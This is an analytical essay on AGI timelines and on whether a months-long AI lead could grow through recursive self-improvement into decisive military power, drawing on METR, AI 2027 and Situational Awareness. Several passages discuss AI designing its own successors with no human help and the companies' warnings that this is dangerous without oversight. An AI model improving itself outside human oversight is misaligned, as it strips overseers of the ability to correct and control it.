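An employer would want a model to succeed more than 50% of the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while its 50% horizon was about five and a half times as long. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would then add about two and a half doublings to the forecast, or ten months at the faster rate and 17 months at the slower one.

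| Task and standard | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% success | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One month of work, 80% success | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| One year of work, 80% success | July 2029 | Summer 2031 |

These dates count from November 2026 and treat a year's work as 2,000 hours. The starting figure could well be off by a factor of two, which would shift all the dates by several months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to separate the best models, and it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks help, but people have mostly estimated how long such tasks take, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each one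 is expensive.

Ajeya Cotra's experience suggests that the noise in time-horizon measurements hasn't hidden a slowdown. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks she thought this was much too low. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon is around the top of her original range.

A subtler problem is that doublings are not all equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look more impressive than it was. It can't explain the recent rise, because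 GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes in August 2025. The time horizon then rose from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months. That is about four doublings, close to the rate METR now reports, though METR changed its tasks in between.

The threshold is a guess here too, because a month-long horizon on software tasks isn't enough to make an AI a general remote worker. METR itself lists reasons why even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, so an employee who does know it might need far less time. The tasks are also mostly software, and their instructions and success criteria are much clearer than those of ordinary work.

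### "AI 2027" and its revisions

A scenario spells out the whole path to AGI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes month by month how a fictional American company automates coding, then AI research, and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose group is now called the AI Futures Project. Many readers took the title as a prediction that this would probably happen in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timeline with them, had expected the first milestone, superhuman coders, to take about three times as long as the others did.

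The detail in the AI 2027 scenario makes it easy to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario's predictions were too aggressive, but far closer than predictions that progress would stall.

Their dates have moved a good deal. One of their milestones is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he cut the horizon he thought such an AI would need, at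 80% success, from three years to one. With horizons doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

By August, the AI Futures Project had come to see a serious weakness in time horizons. It isn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is spring 2028.

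The threshold is easier to defend than a horizon, but the starting point is now uncertain. In an internal survey, Anthropic employees estimated an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029. The forecasting group also tried extrapolating revenue, and was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. But it admits it may have chosen its inputs with its existing views in mind, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

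The forecasts moved again in November, by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

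METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed these forecasters' minds most. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and its estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from other developers.

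Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model failed. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given under a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress this much by November. Most of the simpler extrapolations they tried gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but several of these draw on the same METR report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work, so they aren't independent. The model failed within three months and could be wrong again, in either direction.

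Other people who follow the field closely moved their forecasts in the same direction, but not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the sudden change came from people who should have revised their forecasts months earlier in response to what AI companies were saying. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

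### Surveys and what they ask

AI researchers have given much later dates in surveys. Kannegieter cited one in 2024 in which respondents estimated a 50% chance of automating complex knowledge work, such as AI research, by 2060, and of automating all labour by some point in the 2100s. He noted concerns that people who expect rapid progress might have been more willing to answer.

These figures predate AI that can finish a week's worth of programming, so they are poor evidence about AGI now. They still illustrate how much the definition matters, since the same respondents gave dates at least 40 years apart for two things that people call AGI. The definition also affects the dates on forecasting platforms. The best-known AGI question on Metaculus, a website where the public posts probabilities, requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, so its date depends partly on robotics, which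 Aschenbrenner's definition leaves out.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that fully does the job of an AI researcher or engineer | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
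| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Researchers in the survey Kannegieter cites | AI that automates complex knowledge work | 50% by 2060 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The dates would be later if governments or companies chose to slow down, or if a war cut off the supply of chips. A forecast of "likely in 2027" therefore depends partly on what governments decide to do.

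Experts have made large forecasting errors. *Situational Awareness* reports that in August 2021 professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. The best model got about 50%, well above the top of their range, and the typical machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic. Aschenbrenner chose an example that supports his case for rapid progress. The grades for *AI 2027*'s predictions show the opposite error, because they expected progress sooner than it came.

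### Why the trends might not reach a remote worker

The best-supported objection is that real work is messier than the tests. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a likely explanation. Much of developers' recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a computer can check the answer, as in maths and coding, but hard when it takes a year to learn whether a research direction was good.

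People who expect AGI soon can reply that METR has found similar exponential growth outside software, but from different starting points. If so, AI is behind on messy work but will catch up. But METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A kind of work where AI's horizon is a thousand times shorter than in software would need about ten more doublings, which would take over three years at four months each. Some work may have no such trend. The gap matters less for forecasts of AI that automates AI research, since much of that work is programming with measurable results. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing promising research, though again on tasks with checkable answers.

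Reliability raises a similar difficulty. Kannegieter gives the example of a self-driving car that is right 90% of the time, which nobody would get into. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Extending the curve that fits GPT-5's two published horizons suggests that its 99% horizon would be nearly 300 times shorter than its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes. This is a crude extrapolation, and plenty of jobs don't need 99% reliability, particularly if somebody checks the work. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as the others. If so, a stricter standard would delay the date only by the time it takes to complete a fixed number of doublings.

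In 2024 the more common worry was that developers would run out of text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps for a while, but adds almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner expected companies to get around the shortage by having models practise on problems, and this has largely happened. But practice requires problems with checkable answers, so the shortage of text has partly been replaced by the difficulty of training models on messy work, where answers are hard to check. Lifland still forecasts a slightly later date because of limits on data.

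Shortages of power and money affect forecasts for the 2030s more than forecasts for 2027. Aschenbrenner projects that a single training cluster in 2030 would draw about 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute to slow, not counting any help from AI in research. The slowdown could add years to a forecast of AGI in 2033, but it has little effect on a forecast of AGI next year because companies have already built or started most of the relevant data centres.

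Continual learning, the improvement that comes with months in a job, is harder to fit into any of these methods. A model's training usually ends before its work begins. Aschenbrenner called this the "onboarding problem" and hoped to solve it by letting models read very large amounts of company material at the start of each task. His best example was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials it had just read. He admitted that developers had no good equivalent of the way people turn reading into lasting skill. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by FutureSearch, expects agents to take much longer than *AI 2027* forecasts, and described the bottleneck as "Actually making it work."

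Good notes and a long memory for text may be enough to substitute for continual learning. The trends can't show whether this is so, because the agents METR tests start every task afresh. A forecaster who thinks continual learning needs a separate breakthrough also has to guess when it will come, and such guesses have a poor record.

### "Situational Awareness" after two and a half years

Aschenbrenner predicted the general direction of AI's abilities well. In 2024 he wrote that models were held back mainly because they mostly answered without thinking first, couldn't use a computer, couldn't work independently on something for days, and had no long-term memory. All but the last have changed a great deal. He also correctly guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning would teach models to plan and correct their own errors, so that they could think for longer before answering. Kannegieter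 claimed that language models "can't reason", citing their failures at multiplying five-digit numbers. That claim looks much weaker now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, though his doubts about reliability have held up better.

His compute forecasts were close, at least in scale. He expected a cluster in 2026 to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about one gigawatt. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre in operation had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment. His count of effective compute is harder to check because it depends on treating training compute as a single number that determines what a model can do, an approach the AI Futures Project has become wary of.

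Revenue has come in below his forecast. He expected a large technology company to be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but from a small base.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about China have been his least accurate so far. He expected the Chinese government to recognize the importance of AGI and mount an all-out effort to build it. *AI 2027* predicted a similar change in mid-2026, and its authors now consider that prediction wrong because they have seen no sign that Beijing has merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. Aschenbrenner gave no firm date, so his prediction could still come true. He also thought that developers of open models would struggle to compete once leading companies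 stopped publishing their methods. But in August the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies, which release many such models, were only about seven months behind.

His central forecast runs to the end of 2027, so nobody can judge it yet. When he wrote it, that date was much earlier than most researchers expected, but people who track AI closely now give it close to a 50% chance. His bar was AI that can do the job of an AI researcher. Current models can do a week's worth of the engineering in that job, but they still can't design an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use.

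## Whether a lead of a few months could grow into a large one

In most technologies, a six-month lead gives a country a modest advantage that its rivals soon match. People who favour racing think AI is different because AI can help to improve AI. When AI does AI research, it produces better AI that does the research faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. Whoever gets there first also speeds up first, so a short lead might become a large one. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion".

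### Where the 100 million researchers come from

Aschenbrenner derives his 100 million automated researchers from the chips he expected AI companies to own by 2027. He assumes tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would match the thinking of nearly 200 million people. He sets aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves about 100 million. A company could instead run about a million copies at 100 times human speed.

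The guess about human thought could easily be off by a factor of ten, but this hardly matters because Aschenbrenner's argument only requires a millionfold increase in research effort to make progress ten times faster. At that pace, better algorithms would add about five orders of magnitude to effective compute in one year, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

In 2024, he expected the speed-up to come in stages, because the last parts of a researcher's job might be hard to automate. In 2026 or 2027, AI that does most of the engineering but has blind spots would make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. A year later, AI that can do over 90% of the job would make it at least three times as fast, and the tenfold speed-up would follow in 2028 or 2029. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026, which is at the top of his range for the first stage.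 That estimate supports his argument better than any count of hypothetical researchers does.

### What a six-month lead turns into

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, and crossing some threshold in AI ability multiplies its research speed by s. The follower crosses the same threshold L months later. By then the leader has made

s × L

months of progress, measured at the old pace. With a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the gap is worth 60 months. With a twofold speed-up it is worth 12. The table shows the tenfold case, counting progress from the threshold in months at the old pace.

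| Months since the leader crossed | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 | −3 | 33 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 60 |

A gap worth 12 months of progress is like the difference between today's best model and last year's. A gap worth 60 months is longer than the four years between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent story, and GPT-4.

But the follower is still only six months late. It reaches the leader's month-6 level in month 12, and it reaches each later level six months after the leader as long as it follows the same path at the same speed. A lead that grows in this way gives the leader a much bigger advantage but no more time to use it. The lead is decisive only if the leader can do something in those six months, in war or in trade, that stops the follower from catching up. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*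 cites estimates that Chinese open models are three to seven months behind, and calls a lead of that size "effectively meaningless" for military purposes.

The model also shows why people who expect a large s dislike even short pauses. If a leader with a six-month lead pauses for two months before crossing the threshold and the follower doesn't, the gap falls from 60 months' worth of progress to 40.

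The figure of 60 is too high even on Aschenbrenner's own assumptions, because his tenfold speed-up applies only to algorithms. By his count, about half of the growth in effective compute comes from more computing power, and automated researchers can't make builders finish data centres ten times faster. In six months, the leader would gain 2.5 orders of magnitude from algorithms and 0.25 from computing power. At the old pace of one order of magnitude a year, that much progress would take 33 months, which is still a very large gap.

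A sharp threshold is also unrealistic if the speed-up comes in stages. The gap at any moment is then the progress the leader made in the last L months. A six-month lead equals 12 months of progress at the original speed while the leader is working at double speed, and 18 months at triple speed. The leader may also lose some of its advantage before the follower crosses any threshold, by selling access to a model that helps the follower's researchers.

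### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. If it is roughly right, a developer six months behind Anthropic in August would have had AI leading almost none of its research, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic.

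A quarter of the work is not much of a speed-up by itself, however. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law limits how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share p of the work in no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, then

s = 1 / (1 − p).

With p at 26%, s is only 1.35. For s to reach 10, p has to be 90%. AI also helps with the work that people lead, so the true figure for Anthropic could be higher, but the formula shows why the last few tasks matter so much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company has already run into this problem. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its products and systems, and human review became a new bottleneck.

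Anthropic's estimates of the overall speed-up have been lower than METR's. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's estimate came more than two months later and used a different measure. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR compared how fast Claude was improving at well-specified tasks with the pace a year earlier, and credited much of the difference to AI. Together the two estimates suggest that s was around 1.5 to 2 in the autumn of 2026.

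The companies' leaders describe the change more dramatically. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic had written in June that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, but by that it meant AI that designs and develops its successor with no human help. Its co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

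Both companies also warn that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI described it in December 2025 as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share what they learn about it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid it "without human oversight". He also welcomes a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI to agree on limits.

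Anthropic has an interest in being believed when it says its product is learning to build itself, since it was preparing its first sale of shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, said Anthropic's account contained "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". METR is a more credible source because it takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies do give it free use of their models. But it had to rely on Anthropic's data and interviews with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking most of the key evidence.

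### Whether AI can choose what to try

An automated researcher that only writes code quickly would soon fill the company's chips with pointless experiments. It also needs what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which problems matter and which experiments are worth running. Aschenbrenner describes an intern at a leading laboratory who kept suggesting experiments that a senior researcher called unnecessary because he could already predict the results. Good taste saves compute, and Aschenbrenner expects AI to acquire it by reading every paper and learning from every past experiment.

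*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this with eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. Each run can use up to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and took the best attempt as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 could match it with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human run.

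This is close to a direct test of Aschenbrenner's claim that automated researchers could use compute ten times better than people. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and if that continued it would reach 10 in spring 2027. Before December it doubled every 14 months, and at that rate it would reach 10 in 2029. The evidence for the faster rate is weak. With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the models' final scores show no acceleration. The multiplier may have accelerated when the scores did not because extra experiments add little to a score once the easy gains are gone, so a slightly better score counts as a large saving in compute.

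TasteVal also gives the model its research problem. When AI has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, it does worse than people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches were much less like the human ones. This is a questionable measure of taste, because an idea better than anything people published would count as a miss.

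Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on an unproductive detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged the AI's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Claude's judgement is improving, and it would be a useful second opinion, but the test doesn't show that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

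Anthropic replies that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while big new ideas arrive years apart. If so, a few people with good taste could direct a vast amount of automated work. This is plausible for a speed-up of two or three times. For a tenfold speed-up, by Amdahl's law, the work still left to people would have to fit into a tenth of the time the whole research process takes now.

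### Experiments need chips

A hundred million automated researchers would still have to share the same chips, and many of them might spend much of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner finds his friend James Bradbury's version of this objection the most compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, while perhaps a thousand people do most of the work on algorithms in the leading laboratories. If adding researchers were enough to speed up AI progress, the academics should be contributing far more to the best models. Bradbury thinks a lack of compute holds them back.

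Aschenbrenner replies that there are more like a few thousand good academics, that until recently most of them didn't work on language models, and that they don't know the methods laboratories keep secret. They also can't work at 100 times human speed or spend the equivalent of years looking for bugs in one experiment. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have much more compute for experiments than OpenAI but wasn't pulling far ahead.

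The reply shows that academics are a poor stand-in for automated researchers, but it doesn't show that compute isn't the main limit. To settle the matter, a laboratory would have to add a great deal of research labour, with full access to its secrets, while its supply of chips stayed the same. Anthropic in 2026 is the closest case so far, though its supply of chips was hardly fixed. METR's estimate suggests that the extra labour does speed things up, but only by a factor of about two.

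Researchers can get more from the same chips in several ways. They usually test an idea on a small model and then predict how it will work on a large one. Google's researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips in a few days. Aschenbrenner's colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

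Results from small experiments don't always hold for larger models, however. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But the method they found didn't work cleanly on models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. An automated laboratory that ran thousands of small experiments would still need large ones to find out which of its discoveries worked on large models.

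Training time also limits what a leader can do in six months. A big training run takes months, so Aschenbrenner expects only a handful in the year of the intelligence explosion, each with a much bigger improvement than usual. He suggests giving up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days. Without a shortcut like this, a leader six months ahead might complete only two or three runs before the follower crossed the threshold.

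AI could eventually ease the shortage by designing better chips or running robot factories that make more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats these as separate feedback loops and argues that the time lags in each make a very sudden explosion unlikely. A new chip factory takes years to build, so it can't do much for a country with a six-month lead.

A difference in compute can also make the lead grow in calendar time, which cannot happen in the simple model. Suppose automated research makes the leader ten times faster but the follower only five times faster, because the follower has far fewer chips. The follower then needs 12 months to cover what the leader covered in six, and by the end its delay has grown from six months to 12. A leader with far more chips therefore has much stronger reason to expect a lasting advantage than one that merely starts first.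 By the same reasoning, Chinese access to chips matters more than a month or two of extra speed in American laboratories.

### How long the speed-up would last

Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each further improvement takes more work. Aschenbrenner uses a rough calculation to argue that this won't stop an intelligence explosion. On the past trend, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Once AI does the research, making it 100 times more efficient lets the same chips do 100 times as much research. If the next hundredfold improvement needs only ten times as much effort, each round takes less time than the last.

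The calculation leaves out the computing power behind leading models, which also grew about a hundredfold over those four years. If the extra compute produced much of the progress, ten times the labour wouldn't have been enough by itself. In a year-long explosion, the number of chips would grow only a few times. More efficient algorithms make up for part of this by reducing the compute each experiment needs, but researchers will also want to test their ideas on ever larger models, and nobody knows how these effects balance.

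Aschenbrenner has a fallback argument that doesn't require progress to keep accelerating. Going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million could produce several orders of magnitude of progress before the difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. That seems right if the shortage of chips doesn't prevent it. But a burst of progress widens the lead only temporarily. Suppose that in the tenfold case the easy gains run out after 60 months' worth of progress, and research falls back to its old speed. The leader reaches that point in month 6 and slows down. The follower, still going fast, reaches it in month 12 and is then again only six months' worth of progress behind.

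Leaks would shrink the gap too. If the follower can use each new method two months after the leader finds it, a tenfold speed-up produces a gap worth about 20 months instead of 60, however long the original lead was. Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth protecting, since it told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A thief who copied the automated researcher would gain even more. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner warns that China could use a stolen copy to start its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the United States by taking less care. A lead that comes from better algorithms is especially vulnerable to theft, because an algorithm or a trained model is much easier to steal than a data centre.

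## Whether the leading country would gain decisive power

A large lead in AI ability supports the case for racing only if the leading country can turn that lead into power over the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which is an advantage big enough for "complete world domination". Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, offers a more practical test, under which a state has such an advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* counts it as near-total defeat for China if the Communist Party loses power or China is no longer a great power.

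A country can have an enormous advantage without gaining decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls one such case "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can beat its rivals in most conflicts but still has to fear their nuclear weapons. It uses "strategic monopoly" only for a state that no longer has to fear them. Without a strategic monopoly, the winner can't dictate terms to a nuclear-armed loser, and the loser has time to catch up.

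### The Gulf War and the country of geniuses

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, with guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. According to *Situational Awareness*, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could produce an equally one-sided war.

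At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth only about five years of military progress, far less than the 20 to 30 years' lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on what the first superintelligent systems might do immediately, such as shutting down an enemy's forces by hacking or threatening its leaders with swarms of small drones.

The Gulf War is also an odd example of decisive power. The coalition spent five months moving its forces into place and another five weeks bombing before the ground war began, and Saddam Hussein stayed in office for 12 more years. Most importantly, Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

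Dario Amodei makes a broader case. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he compared powerful AI, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", to a new country of 10 million people, each with the ability of a Nobel Prize winner in any field. He expects it to speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. By January he was calling it possibly "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his September warning that Chinese projects with a lead would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei also worries about who would command the drones. He told an interviewer that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, but one person could control an army of drones (Business Today, 2026).

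Superintelligence might give its owner a weapon that gets past an enemy's cyber defences and disables its command systems. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls this a "wonder weapon". Superintelligence might instead make its owner so productive that rivals can't keep up. A wonder weapon could be decisive within a six-month lead, whereas outgrowing a rival takes years.

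### What it would take to prevent nuclear retaliation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. It would also have to remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, which is much harder.

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Luisa Rodriguez that striking first would be suicidal as long as both sides have this capability. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection Perry World House produced with the RAND Corporation, political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection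 it gives. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its few nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. With nuclear weapons, he compares it to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a government fighting for its survival will bid very high.

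To escape this, the leading country would have to find and destroy almost all of its rival's weapons and stop the rest. Submarines are probably the hardest to find. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how AI might help. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that a radar satellite can detect. Satellites with lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. These methods give only brief sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine in between, which they can't yet do well without human help. The attacker would then have to sink all the submarines within minutes. The rival could send out decoys or move its submarines to a large lake, such as Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't go.

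Mobile missile launchers, which China and Russia have and the United States doesn't, disperse and hide in a crisis, but they are easy to destroy once an attacker knows where they are. Radar satellites could search for them, and AI could go through far more images than human analysts can. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that the information would have to be accurate, cover the whole force and arrive quickly enough to guide a strike. A half-hour-old image is of little use if the launcher has since driven into a tunnel.

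Missile silos can't move, but their owner can launch the missiles as soon as its sensors detect an attack, so the attacker has to strike very fast or interfere with the command network. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes. Pimpale doubts that AI could simply hack a rival's warning system, but he thinks it could create enough confusion to delay a response. Fearon expects governments to isolate command networks more thoroughly and to back up their encryption with printed code tables. Isolation can fail, though. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. But disabling a command network usually works only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

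Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99% of which Israel and its allies intercepted. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could each have destroyed a city. Pimpale envisions tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit, an idea from the 1980s that the United States is now reviving in its Golden Dome programme. A rival could respond with missiles that change course unpredictably, or surround its warheads with decoys. It could also avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon asks why a government couldn't smuggle in a small bomb the way criminals smuggle drugs.

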